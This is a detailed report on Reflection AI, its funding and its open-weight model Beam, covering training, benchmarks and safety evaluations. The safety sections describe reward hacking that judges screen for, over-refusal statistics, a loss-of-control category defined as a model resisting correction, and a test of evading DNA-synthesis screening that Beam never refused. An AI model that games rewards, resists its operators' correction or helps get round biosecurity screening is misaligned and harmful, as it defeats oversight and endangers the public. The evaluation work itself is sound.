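# Reflection AI: from coding agents to open-weight frontier models

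## The company's record: founders, money and the move to open weights

Reflection AI is a New York company that builds language models and lets anyone download them. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both former researchers at Google DeepMind, founded it in 2024. It first built software agents for programmers. In October 2025 it raised about $2 billion to build an American counterpart to DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory known for cheap, freely downloadable models. On 16 October 2026 it released the first model of its own, Beam.

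A language model consists of weights (also called parameters), the numbers it learned in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. They determine how the model turns the text it receives into the text it writes. It processes both as tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly keep theirs private, so customers send prompts through an interface and get answers back (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though its data and code may stay private. "Open-weight" is therefore more exact than "open source", which many news reports on Reflection use to mean the same thing.

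Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning come up repeatedly in Reflection's history. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, such as a bank's own records. The owner of a closed model decides who may fine-tune it and how, while anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can make that choice themselves.

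### Coding agents first

The founders' field is reinforcement learning. Antonoglou worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and then on AlphaZero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. He then led the development of MuZero, which mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. This account comes from Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Reflection*, a favorable announcement by an investor, but the projects are well known. Antonoglou later helped lead post-training (the stages after a model's first, general training) for Gemini, Google's family of language models, and met Laskin there. Laskin had contributed to Gemini and to several agent projects, according to The Decoder.

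Their first thesis was that autonomous coding is a route to more general AI. An agent here is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. Sequoia Capital described a future in which developers direct coding agents that build and maintain software and, much later, everyone directs "superintelligent agents" that do all kinds of office work. Code suits the founders' methods, much as Go does, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, so a computer can grade millions of attempts without a human judge. The thesis also depends on whether skill learned that way carries over to work with no such test.

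Reflection spent its first year out of public view and launched in March 2025 with $130 million in funding. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, the money came from a $25 million seed round and a $105 million Series A. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Sequoia led the Series A, and other investors in that round included Alexandr Wang and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts Reflection's valuation at the time at about $545 million.

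Reflection AI launched its first product, a code-explaining tool called Asimov, in July 2025. The company argued in *Introducing Asimov* that writing code takes up only a tenth of an engineer's time on a large codebase, while comprehension and design can take as much as 70%, yet rival products concentrated on the writing. Asimov took in a customer's whole codebase along with architecture documents, GitHub threads and chat history. Many small agents, called "retrievers", searched this material for information relevant to an engineer's question, and one larger reasoning agent, the "combiner", put their findings together into an answer. Engineers could also tell Asimov facts to remember, and an organisation could control who could edit them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the agents ran inside the customer's own cloud environment, so the data stayed under the customer's control.

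Reflection published one comparison, a blind test in which maintainers of some of the largest open-source projects judged answers to complex questions. It reported that they preferred Asimov's answers to those of other coding products 60–80% of the time. The Decoder reports 82% for Asimov and 63% for Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4, from what it calls an internal, non-independent survey. Those shares add up to 145%, so they can't come from a head-to-head contest between the two products, and each must have been compared with some other set of answers. The text of Reflection's post doesn't include the number of judges or questions.

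Asimov ran on other companies' models, as FutureSearch notes. Even a well-run comparison would therefore have provided very little evidence about the question that matters most for what came next, whether Reflection could train a competitive model itself. A good result would have been evidence for Reflection's way of searching and combining, and for the quality of the models it used.

### The turn to open weights

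Before Reflection announced its new funding round, McLaughlin, Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *Reflection AI Targets $1 Billion to Take on Meta, DeepSeek* that the company was in talks to raise more than $1 billion for open-source language models. Reflection announced a $2 billion round on 9 October 2025, and its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), confirms the amount and date. The round valued the company at $8 billion, nearly fifteen times its valuation seven months earlier.

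Accounts of the round differ. According to a Reuters dispatch carried by the radio station WDEZ, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, led the round, with money from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Citi, and 1789 Capital, a private equity firm backed by Donald Trump Jr. Lightspeed and Sequoia invested again. The TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of an interview with Laskin, names the investment firm DST as a leader of the round and omits Nvidia. The data site DefiLlama records two instalments, $1 billion in October and $1.21 billion in December. Reuters is the safer source on who led the round, and the instalments may explain why some totals are slightly above $2 billion.

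The plan was to publish the weights of Reflection's models and to keep the training data and most of the training pipeline private. The company then had about 60 people, had secured computing capacity, and intended to release a frontier language model the following year, according to eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge*. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for models at or near the best available.)

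In a post on X that Dataconomy reproduces, Reflection said it had built a platform for training large models with reinforcement learning, of a kind "once thought possible only inside the world's top labs". The platform could train mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and so cost less to run. Reflection said it had seen the approach work "first-hand" on autonomous coding and would now apply the same methods to agents in general. The argument is plausible, since the machinery for running and scoring huge numbers of attempts is much the same whatever the task. But nobody outside the company had seen the results. Reflection had released no model, and the one product customers could try used other firms' models, so investors were relying on the founders' records and an internal result.

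The case for demand was easier to check. Laskin called the project an "American DeepSeek". According to the TBPN Digest's summary, he argued that legal exposure, doubts about where the training data came from, and compliance rules on Chinese AI effectively prevent many enterprises from using DeepSeek's models. These obstacles remain even when a company runs the model on its own machines and sends nothing to China. A year later, *A powerful new model from startup Reflection* (Olson, 2026) reported that banks and the Pentagon balk at capable Chinese models because of security risks. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) likewise describes the likely users as Western companies and governments that can't or don't want to use Chinese models.

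That group is only part of the market. Marshall (2026) points out in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that many US companies were already adopting Chinese open models for their low cost. To win those buyers, Reflection has to compete on price and quality like anyone else.

Reflection's stated mission is to build superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, and make it available to everyone. The company therefore also argues for openness on principle, saying it will keep such power from being "captured by a few", and cites the internet and the Linux operating system as precedents.

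David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, welcomed the news and said that much of the world would want the lower cost, customisability and control that open models offer, according to eWeek. OpenAI had already released an open-weight model in two sizes that August, its first since GPT-2, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### 2026: a bigger round and a late model

By March 2026 Reflection was in talks to raise another $2.5 billion at a valuation of $25 billion before the new money. Earlier that month it had sought a valuation of $20 billion, according to *Reflection AI targets $25 billion valuation as JPMorgan explores investment* (Cygnus, 2026). JPMorgan Chase was discussing an investment in the round through its Security and Resiliency Initiative.

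Sources disagree on when the round closed. Doolpa's *Reflection AI Eyes $2.5B Round at $25B Valuation* (2026), not a strong source, reported it as still open on 29 March. Laskin, the chief executive, appeared on CNBC on 23 April, and Reflection AI's own list of press coverage includes the appearance under a headline stating that he confirmed the round had closed. Yet Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026) reported that Laskin told CNBC that same month that the company "was raising" at that valuation. Sacra dates the round to March and DefiLlama to 11 May. The sources agree much more closely on the amounts. A $25 billion valuation before the investment plus $2.5 billion of new money gives the $27.5 billion that both databases record, and the three main fundraisings ($130 million, $2 billion and $2.5 billion) add up to Sacra's total of about $4.63 billion.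 It is reasonable to treat the round as closed by mid-May, though Reflection has confirmed the terms only through Laskin's interview.

Much of this money goes on computing. In June Reflection agreed to rent Nvidia GB300 chips at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre, in a deal worth up to $6.3 billion, and in July it added about $1 billion of capacity from the cloud provider Nebius. FutureSearch puts the SpaceX rent at roughly $150 million a month, under a lease that either side can end on 90 days' notice. At that rate, $6.3 billion would cover three and a half years, and rent for the notice period would be about $450 million. The notice terms protect Reflection if money runs low, but they also let SpaceX take the capacity back within three months. A year's rent is about $1.8 billion, so everything Reflection has raised would pay for about two and a half years on Colossus 2, with nothing left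 for Nebius or salaries. Reflection's staff had meanwhile grown to around 230.

In May, Reflection joined a group of companies that the Pentagon cleared to deploy AI on classified networks. It also agreed that month to supply models to the Department of Energy for the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science. According to FutureSearch, the Energy agreement covers 17 national laboratories, and both deals, like one with the Shinsegae Group in South Korea, are memoranda that state no price. The government agreements show official interest in an American supplier, but they can't be evidence of the model's quality, because no Reflection model was public in May.

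Reflection first planned to release a model in early 2026, but the date slipped. At Davos in January, Antonoglou said the company would release what it hoped would be "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" later in the year (Heath, 2026, *Inside Reflection*). The company was still saying "later this year" in July. In August, FutureSearch found no public model, and its median forecast for the release was 25 January 2027.

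According to Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, Reflection announced Beam on 5 October, opened an early version to a select group from a waitlist, and promised to release the weights later that month, after its last safety tests and evaluations. Nobody outside the company could download the model until 16 October, though some reports give 5 October as the release date. Reflection therefore kept its promise of a model in 2026 but missed the earlier target. Beam also fell short of Antonoglou's hope because, by Reflection's own account, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was still more capable.

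Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, lists what the company released alongside the weights: several compressed versions for cheaper hardware, code templates for fine-tuning, tools that measure how a customer's changes affect the model's abilities and safety guardrails, and ready-made settings for the software that runs such models. The training data isn't on the list, which fits the 2025 plan. The Apache 2.0 licence on the weights lets anyone alter the model, use it commercially and sell it. The day before Beam's release, Meta had released its own open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, on tighter terms. Marshall notes that a company that earns over $20 million and wants to charge others for hosted use of Meta's model must first reach a separate agreement with Meta.

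### Earning money from a free model

Reflection gave up that kind of protection, so a cloud company can host Beam and charge for it without owing Reflection anything. Reflection therefore has to earn its income from services around the model, such as its own hosted version. That version was in a free public test when the weights came out and had no price yet. Partners such as Baseten, which runs models for others, set their own prices.

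Reflection's larger plan is to build what it calls an "AI factory". Olson describes an institution combining its own data and computing power with Reflection's models to create a customised system that it would control. Hedge funds and trading firms, which guard their data closely, are among those eager to build such systems. In the conference talk *RL for Autonomous Coding*, Chowdhery (2025) outlines a similar product made up of customisable models, software for running agents, and infrastructure to run both on the customer's machines or through partners. The partnership with Shinsegae is the first trial of the idea, and FutureSearch puts the planned Korean site's capacity at 250 megawatts.

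There is some reason to think buyers exist. Forlini writes that large companies increasingly turn to open models for control over data and costs, even where closed models perform better. But Olson reports that open-weight models still account for a small share of use among corporate customers, who spend far more than anyone else. FutureSearch's median forecast for Reflection's revenue at the end of 2027 is $60 million a year, with a range from $5 million to $380 million. That is one forecaster's estimate, and a few large government contracts could prove it wrong, but even a year's revenue at the top of the range would pay for less than three months on Colossus 2. Reflection will therefore depend on investors for at least the next year or two.

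Nvidia, which has invested $800 million according to the Financial Times, is probably the investor with the most to gain. If it invested all of that at the $8 billion valuation, and if that valuation included the new money, Nvidia bought about a tenth of the company. At the price of the 2026 round, that stake would be worth about $2.5 billion on paper. Nvidia also makes the chips in the servers that Reflection rents from SpaceX and Nebius, so part of its investment returns to it through those companies as demand for its products.

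Nvidia's interest in open models extends beyond one customer. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open models support national prosperity because startups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one from scratch. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since every organisation that runs its own model needs chips. Olson notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has for years promoted "AI factories" that combine computing hardware with open models. Nvidia also makes its own open model, Nemotron, so it competes with Reflection while funding it.

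On 10 October, five days after the Beam announcement, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in Reflection or to buy it. One option was an "acqui-hire", in which Nvidia would hire the staff and license the technology without buying the company, which might avoid a lengthy regulatory review. The paper's sources thought an agreement was possible within weeks, but also that the talks could collapse. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Bloomberg's source described a more limited deal, either a larger investment or a supply of computing power, with no terms agreed (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*).

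No deal has followed. *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal* (Mark, 2026) still described the talks as early-stage on 30 November, though the post relies entirely on reporting by the Financial Times and Bloomberg. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, also does not count the talks as a completed deal. Regulators may influence the form of any agreement. Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, the site where people download Beam, for $12.93 billion. The Justice Department is also investigating whether Nvidia structured a licensing deal with the chip startup Groq, whose two top executives joined Nvidia, to avoid antitrust review.

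## How Beam was trained and how it performs

A buyer of Reflection would be paying mainly for its ability to train models, and Beam is the only public evidence of that ability. Most public information about Beam's training comes from Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam's performance is easier to check because other organisations have run the model.

### The design, and the hardware it needs

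Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 23.4 billion of them, about 4.7%, for any one token. A token passes through 52 layers in turn, 49 of which each contain 256 small sub-networks called experts. In each of those 49 layers, a router scores the experts for that token, and the eight with the highest scores process it. Eight out of 256 is only 3.1%, but every token also uses the parts of the model outside the experts, chiefly attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier in the text. Based on the published dimensions, the experts hold about 493 billion parameters and the rest of the model holds about 8 billion. Each token uses about 15.4 billion of the expert parameters plus the other 8 billion, which matches the official figure of 23.4 billion.

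A mixture-of-experts model can fail in training if the router sends most tokens to a few experts and the others learn little. Reflection corrected for this during training, and by the end of pretraining the most-used expert received only 1.04 times an even share of tokens.

The design reduces computation but not memory, because the model may use any of the experts for the next token, so all of them have to be loaded. The weights need an estimated 1,000 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, the precision at which Reflection trained the model, and about 500 at 1 byte. When Reflection spread the 2-byte weights over four Nvidia B300 chips, they took up 234.7 gibibytes on each, or about 1,008 gigabytes in all. That left room for only 213,000 tokens of text, so this version needs eight chips to handle the million tokens that Reflection advertises. The 1-byte version can handle a million tokens on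 four chips, as can a smaller version that stores the experts at about 4 bits per parameter.

No ordinary PC can hold any of these versions. A company, university or ministry with one large data-centre server can run Beam privately, and everyone else has to rent such a server or use a hosted copy. Reflection reports that compression lowers quality only slightly, with the 1-byte version keeping 99.9% of the original's median benchmark score and the 4-bit version 99.0%.

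### Pretraining and the longer context

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens over 21.9 days, using 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. Of these tokens, 13.7 trillion were distinct, so the average passage appeared 1.7 times. Code and English web pages each made up about 35% of the mixture, science and mathematics 24%, and web pages in all other languages 5%. The usual estimate of training compute is 6 operations per active parameter per token. For Beam that is 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

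Reflection put much of its effort into choosing Beam's training text. Widely used web filters would have removed 80–88% of the mathematics, science and code pages that it kept, about 1.8 trillion tokens. It therefore sorted pages by subject first and wrote separate filters for each.

Reflection tested each change to the data or design on a "ladder" of smaller models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. For the existing recipe, it fitted a curve, L = aC^b + c, that relates the model's prediction error L to the training compute C. It used the curve to estimate how much compute the existing recipe would have needed to match the new recipe's error, then divided that by the compute the new recipe had used. It treated any gain under 5% as possible noise. By this measure, training with a popular open classifier of web-page quality would have needed 1.35 times as much compute to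 match the results from Reflection's own classifier. The full-size model's error was close to what the curve had predicted. This may be the most valuable result in the report for a company about to rent far more computing power, because it suggests Reflection can plan a large run from small ones.

Next came a stage that Reflection calls midtraining. The first part used 850 billion tokens, nearly half of them about coding, in stretches of up to 32,000 tokens. The second part used 100 billion tokens to extend the context, the amount of text the model can take in at once, to 512,000 tokens. The advertised context of a million tokens is twice the length of the longest text Beam trained on in this stage. Reflection bases that claim on RULER, a test of retrieving and combining facts from long texts, where the model, tested before post-training, still performed well at a million tokens.

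Reflection also used many open models from other developers in this stage to rewrite source material, solve problems and check the results. It doesn't name these models in its account of the process, though customers who choose Beam to avoid Chinese AI may want to know which ones it used.

### Four weeks of reinforcement learning

Reflection then trained one copy of the model for capability, using about 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks. The copy made more than 100 million attempts at nearly a million tasks. By a rough count, this training run took 7 million chip-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pretraining. Most of the chips produced attempts, while about a fifth or a sixth adjusted the weights.

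A typical software task starts from a real change to a public codebase. An agent rebuilds the code as it stood before the change, then writes a task description and a verifier, a program that runs tests on the result. The verifier must fail on the old code and pass once the original change is applied. Other models, which Reflection calls judges, then look for tests that require something missing from the description, or that are so weak that an incomplete solution passes. Reflection discards tasks that fail these checks.

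During training, the model works on the code in a sealed environment and submits a patch. A separate environment applies the patch and runs the tests, so the model can't tamper with the verifier. Reflection also removes the codebase's later history, where the model could find the answer. If the patch passes, a judge checks it for reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a trick such as writing the expected outputs directly into the code. If the judge finds any, the patch gets no credit for correctness.

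Each attempt's reward is its correctness score minus a penalty proportional to its length. The method compares attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely, so a task that all attempts pass or all attempts fail provides almost no training signal. Reflection therefore cut several million candidate tasks to under a million. The length penalty explains much of Beam's later behavior, because the shorter of two correct solutions gets a higher reward. Users can also set an effort level, and an attempt that exceeded its budget in training got no credit for correctness.

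Half of all attempts finished within about 12 minutes, but some took more than six hours. Reflection kept updating the weights without waiting for slow attempts to finish, so a long attempt could begin under one version of the model and end under a later one.

Some evidence suggests that the skills carried over to other kinds of work. The run included no web-search tasks until it was 83% complete, yet the score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27% and 83% marks. A gain of about eight points on one test is only modest support for the founders' thesis that training on checkable work leads to more general ability. Reflection also reports that scores were still rising when the run ended.

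### Merging two teachers

Reflection separately trained a second copy of the model for safe behaviour, then merged the two copies using a method it calls multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A student model, which became Beam, produced its own answers and attempts at tasks. For each token the student wrote, a teacher model supplied the probabilities it would have given to each of about 152,000 possible tokens. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, without using scores from tests or judges.

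The student therefore received a correction at every step of an attempt, whereas reinforcement learning gives one score for the whole attempt. It also learned from situations it had got into itself, including its own mistakes. The length of its answers and the probability it gave to its own words levelled off after about 50 training steps.

### Reflection's own scores

Reflection compared Beam with open-weight models from the United States and China. In the selected results below, DeepSWE contains original software engineering tasks, and Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and GPQA Diamond contain expert-level questions, and AutomationBench covers business tasks that span several applications.

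| Model | Active parameters (billions) | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | HLE, no tools | GPQA Diamond | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (US) | 23.4 | 43.3 | 80.1 | 36.0 | 90.6 | 39.3 |
| Inkling (US) | 41 | – | 63.8 | 29.7 | 87.2 | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (US) | 55 | – | 56.4 | 26.7 | 87 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | 40 | 44.0 | 81.0 | 40.5 | 91.2 | 26.2 |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | 40 | 61.0 | 88.2 | 42.3 | 91.7 | 48.2 |
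| Qwen 3.8 Max (China) | 95 | 51.0 | 86.6 | 43.6 | 92.6 | 39.8 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 104 | 68.0 | 88.3 | 46.9 | 93.5 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (China) | 16 | 74.2 | 90.6 | 39.1 | 90.9 | 54.8 |

Beam clearly beats the two American models at coding, with fewer active parameters than either. It roughly matches GLM-5.2, the model Reflection set out to rival, but GLM-5.3 is well ahead. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses fewer active parameters than Beam and still scores higher on eight of the ten tests for which Reflection lists both, so Beam's small active size can't explain why it trails the leading models. Reflection's comparison leaves out Muse Spark Open, which Meta calls the most capable American open-weight model, according to Marshall.

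Beam also trails in web search, with 76.8 on BrowseComp against 91.2 for Kimi K3. It scored 31.8 on a test of answering questions about codebases, which Reflection's earlier product Asimov was built to do. Reflection lists 61.0 for GLM-5.3 and 68.0 for Kimi K3 on the same test, but these figures are identical to the two models' DeepSWE scores, so one pair may be a copying error.

Reflection removed training tasks that closely resembled test questions. It identified them by comparing strings of characters, which the company acknowledges can miss paraphrases and translations. This is one reason to give more weight to tests that outsiders ran on newer questions.

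### Independent scores

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, gives Beam a score of 18 on its Intelligence Index in *Comparison of Open Source Models*. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open models with 47, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 each score 32. The index combines nine evaluations. Raschka (2026) explains that knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score, and warns that scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable.

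This gap is much larger than the one in Reflection's own results. The index uses harder and newer tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.1, whereas Reflection reported results on version 2.1. On version 2.1, Beam and the best Chinese models all score between 80 and 91, which leaves little room for the leaders to score much higher than the rest.

The index results also weaken Reflection's claim that Beam "advances the Western open-weight frontier". The claim was fair relative to Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra, the two Western models in Reflection's comparison. But Inkling 2 Small, a newer model from the American company Thinking Machines, scores 31 with 17 billion active parameters, and Mistral Large 4, from France, scores 26. FutureSearch gives Reflection an 8% chance of leading the open models on this index at any point before 2028.

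The models' scores differ more on long professional assignments. Beam isn't yet a substitute for a leading closed model in hard, open-ended office work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests give agents realistic requests and leave them to work out what needs doing. Beam scored 1.2% in healthcare and 1.5% in finance, compared with 48.3% and 42.5% for Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5. Most open models also do badly. Kimi K3 scored 4% and 5.5%, though in finance Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 17% and Inkling 2 Small 14.3%. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on the Intelligence Index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so Claude Opus 5.5 isn't the top closed model overall.

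### Does Beam need three to four times less compute?

Reflection's main selling point is efficiency. It says Beam needs "3-4x less inference compute than many models of its class", inference being the running of a finished model. It makes the claim in the report's abstract and introduction, without naming the rival models there or showing the calculation. A plausible reconstruction uses the standard rule of about two operations per active parameter for each token, so that

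compute per task ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens written.

GLM-5.2 has 1.7 times as many active parameters as Beam, so it would use three to four times Beam's compute only if it also generated about 1.8 to 2.3 times as many tokens. Kimi K3 has 4.4 times Beam's active parameters and would exceed the claimed ratio even if it generated only as many tokens as Beam.

Artificial Analysis publishes figures that allow an outside check. It calculates time per task by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by its speed, so multiplying time by speed gives the number of tokens. The last two columns below are estimates made this way from rounded figures.

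| Model | Intelligence Index | Minutes per task | Tokens per second | Tokens written per task | Compute relative to Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 18 | 1.6 | 351 | 34,000 | 1 |
| K2 Horizon | 18 | 3.7 | 285 | 63,000 | 1.8 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 31 | 24.5 | 102 | 150,000 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 13.3 | 175 | 140,000 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | 27.4 | 72 | 118,000 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 | 34.1 | 35 | 72,000 | 9.4 |

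Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists somewhat different times and speeds for the Chinese models, but they give nearly the same token counts, which suggests the method is sound.

Beam writes very little, and a three- to fourfold advantage is a reasonable figure on this measure. But most of the models that use that much more compute also score far higher. K2 Horizon, from the Institute of Foundation Models, is the fairest comparison because it has the same index score and almost the same number of active parameters. Beam's advantage over it is a little under twofold.

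The formula also leaves out the work of processing input, and agents read a great deal. In the recorded coding sessions that Reflection used to test its servers, each request contained 80,000 to 100,000 tokens of input. The server could reuse earlier results for about 95% of that input, but it still had to process several thousand new tokens per request. The formula also treats arithmetic as the bottleneck. Reflection notes that when a large mixture-of-experts model generates text, the chips mostly wait for data to arrive from memory, so halving the arithmetic doesn't halve the cost of running the model.

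Reflection addresses that problem separately, with a small "drafter" model that predicts several tokens ahead for Beam to check in one pass. This made text generation 1.9 to 3.0 times faster in Reflection's tests. The gain helps explain Beam's speed but isn't part of the claim about compute.

Beam has no clear advantage in price per token. Artificial Analysis lists $0.23 for Beam and $0.18 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, apparently per million tokens. But Beam writes fewer tokens per task, so if those prices applied evenly to all output, its output for an average task would cost about a third as much as DeepSeek's. The total saving would be smaller where input makes up most of the bill. Beam therefore makes most sense for large volumes of routine tasks that it can reliably complete, where speed and cost matter more than peak ability.

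### What Reflection released and what it kept

Reflection released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence in the three precisions described above, along with the drafter, recipes for further training and Mirror CLI, a command-line harness for running Beam as an agent. The technical report also includes many details that competitors usually keep private, such as the exact learning rate, failed experiments and the rules for filtering tasks.

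Deutscher's list of released items omits the training data, the roughly one million reinforcement-learning tasks and their verifiers, and Unicron, the in-house training software. An outside team can therefore adapt Beam and copy many of its methods, but it can't retrain the model from scratch or search the training data for leaked test questions.

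## Reflection's safety rules and the safety tests of Beam

Anyone who can adapt Beam can also remove its safeguards, and Reflection can't recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. In October 2025, a year before it had a model, the company argued that openness makes AI safer because outside researchers can examine the models, and that the answer to AI safety was "rigorous science conducted in the open". It also acknowledged the risks of open access and said it was investing in evaluation methods, security research and standards for responsible release, according to eeNews Europe's *reflection raises 2b to build frontier open intelligence*.

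Reflection had no widely recognised rules for severe risks in December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review published that month by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published such rules, and Reflection isn't among them. In January the company advertised for a safety lead to attack its own models and turn the findings into guardrails (Reflection AI's *Member of Technical Staff*, 2026). The lead would also check every release against risk thresholds, a role the company described as "a critical gatekeeper for our open weight releases". In May it advertised for a manager of evaluation and safety programmes (Reflection AI's *Research Program Manager*, 2026). Its published rules now consist of the Open Safety Framework. Another Reflection AI advertisement, also titled *Member of Technical Staff*, names the framework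 alongside a separate Beam Safety Technical Report.

### The Open Safety Framework

The framework covers biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, where a model acts in ways its operators can't correct or stop. Reflection rated Beam "Limited" on all four. Compared with similar open-weight models, a Limited model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or increase threats.

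In Beam's main technical report, Reflection also describes a Critical rating for two of the categories. In cyber offence, a model is Critical if it contributes decisively to a severe attack or a broad weakening of defences, in a way that no released open model or poorly safeguarded frontier model could have. In loss of control, a model is Critical if it resists correction so strongly that operators can no longer reliably observe, steer or stop it. The safety chapter names no rating between Limited and Critical, and it does not specify who assigns the ratings or whether a Critical rating would block a release.

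Reflection's rules rely heavily on the word "material", which the company does not quantify. Other developers' rules have the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which predates Beam, scored every company it examined below 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe", without measurable conditions. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks outside their fixed categories.

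Reflection's rating also depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. A model with dangerous abilities can therefore be rated Limited if similar open models have the same abilities, so most of the tests compare Beam with competing models.

Because releasing weights is irreversible, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends staged releases and support for defenders. Beam's eleven days of early access were a short stage of this kind. But the main technical report is dated November, so outsiders could not study its detailed results until the weights were public.

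### Teaching Beam when to refuse

Beam's safety behaviour comes largely from the safety teacher, the separately trained copy that Reflection later merged with the capability copy. Before that, Reflection had removed sexual material, unnecessary personal data and practical hacking material, such as malware source code, from the pretraining text. It plans to add filters for individual harms in future models, so Beam's pretraining apparently had no dedicated filter for, say, knowledge of dangerous pathogens.

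The safety teacher first learned from example answers. To make them, Reflection gave a model its safety policy and a request, and collected several answers with their reasoning. A judge model discarded answers that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model then rewrote the remaining reasoning as general thinking about safety that didn't recite the policy. Reflection trained the teacher on these examples without showing it the policy, so it had to learn to reason about safety itself. Some examples started in the middle of a conversation that had already turned harmful, to teach it to recover. After each round, Reflection attacked the new version and added the successful attacks to the data. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the teacher's data at this stage.

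During the reinforcement learning that followed, a judge gave credit for answering harmless requests and for refusing or redirecting harmful ones, so in principle training penalised both needless refusals and harmful answers. But the mixture had five harmful tasks for every harmless one, so a model that refused everything would have passed five-sixths of them. The teacher became more cautious, with its success rising by 8.3% on harmful requests and falling by 10.5% on harmless ones. Merging then reversed much of this, lowering success on harmful requests by 4.4% and raising it on harmless ones by 9.9%. If Reflection measured each change from the previous stage, the two stages together left Beam about 3.5% better on harmful requests and 1.6% worse on harmless ones.

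The size of the teacher made a bigger difference. Reflection trained teachers of 100 billion and 501 billion parameters on the same data with the same recipe. On an early version of Reflection's in-house test, the larger teacher had a 48.7% lower rate of over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it looks harmful. Its success on harmful requests was 3.1% lower. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from better judgement, and a small part from a greater willingness to answer anything.

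### Biological and chemical weapons

Reflection gathered more evidence on biology than on any other severe risk. It ran Beam and 12 other open models on four sets of expert questions. The expert figures below are reference points, and in most cases the experts answered only questions in their own field.

| Subject of the questions | Beam | Expert reference | Beam's rank among 13 | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
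| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 8th | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| Advanced biological research | 37.9% | 14% | 8th | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology laboratory methods | 52.0% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 61.0% | 31% | 1st | Beam, 61.0% |

Beam ranks highest on the subjects closest to misuse, although it is much weaker than Kimi K3 in general ability. The top five models on the pathogen questions score within one percentage point of each other, which supports Reflection's argument that Beam adds little to what was already available.

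Beam did less well on two tasks that require working with DNA sequences in software, ranking eleventh on both. One of them tests whether a model can get a sequence past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Beam never refused this task. Its average score was 27.9%, which rose to 51.6%, the fifth-highest result, when only the best of three attempts counted.

A separate test measured refusals directly, using 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should decline. Beam declined 64.6%, second to Meta's Muse Glimmer at 77.1%. Ten of the other models declined 35.9% or fewer. Beam declined far more often than most open models, but it still gave a substantive response, correct or not, to more than a third of the requests linked to catastrophic harm. It answered 97.2% of the harmless biology questions.

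Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, and an expert graded the plans. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total.

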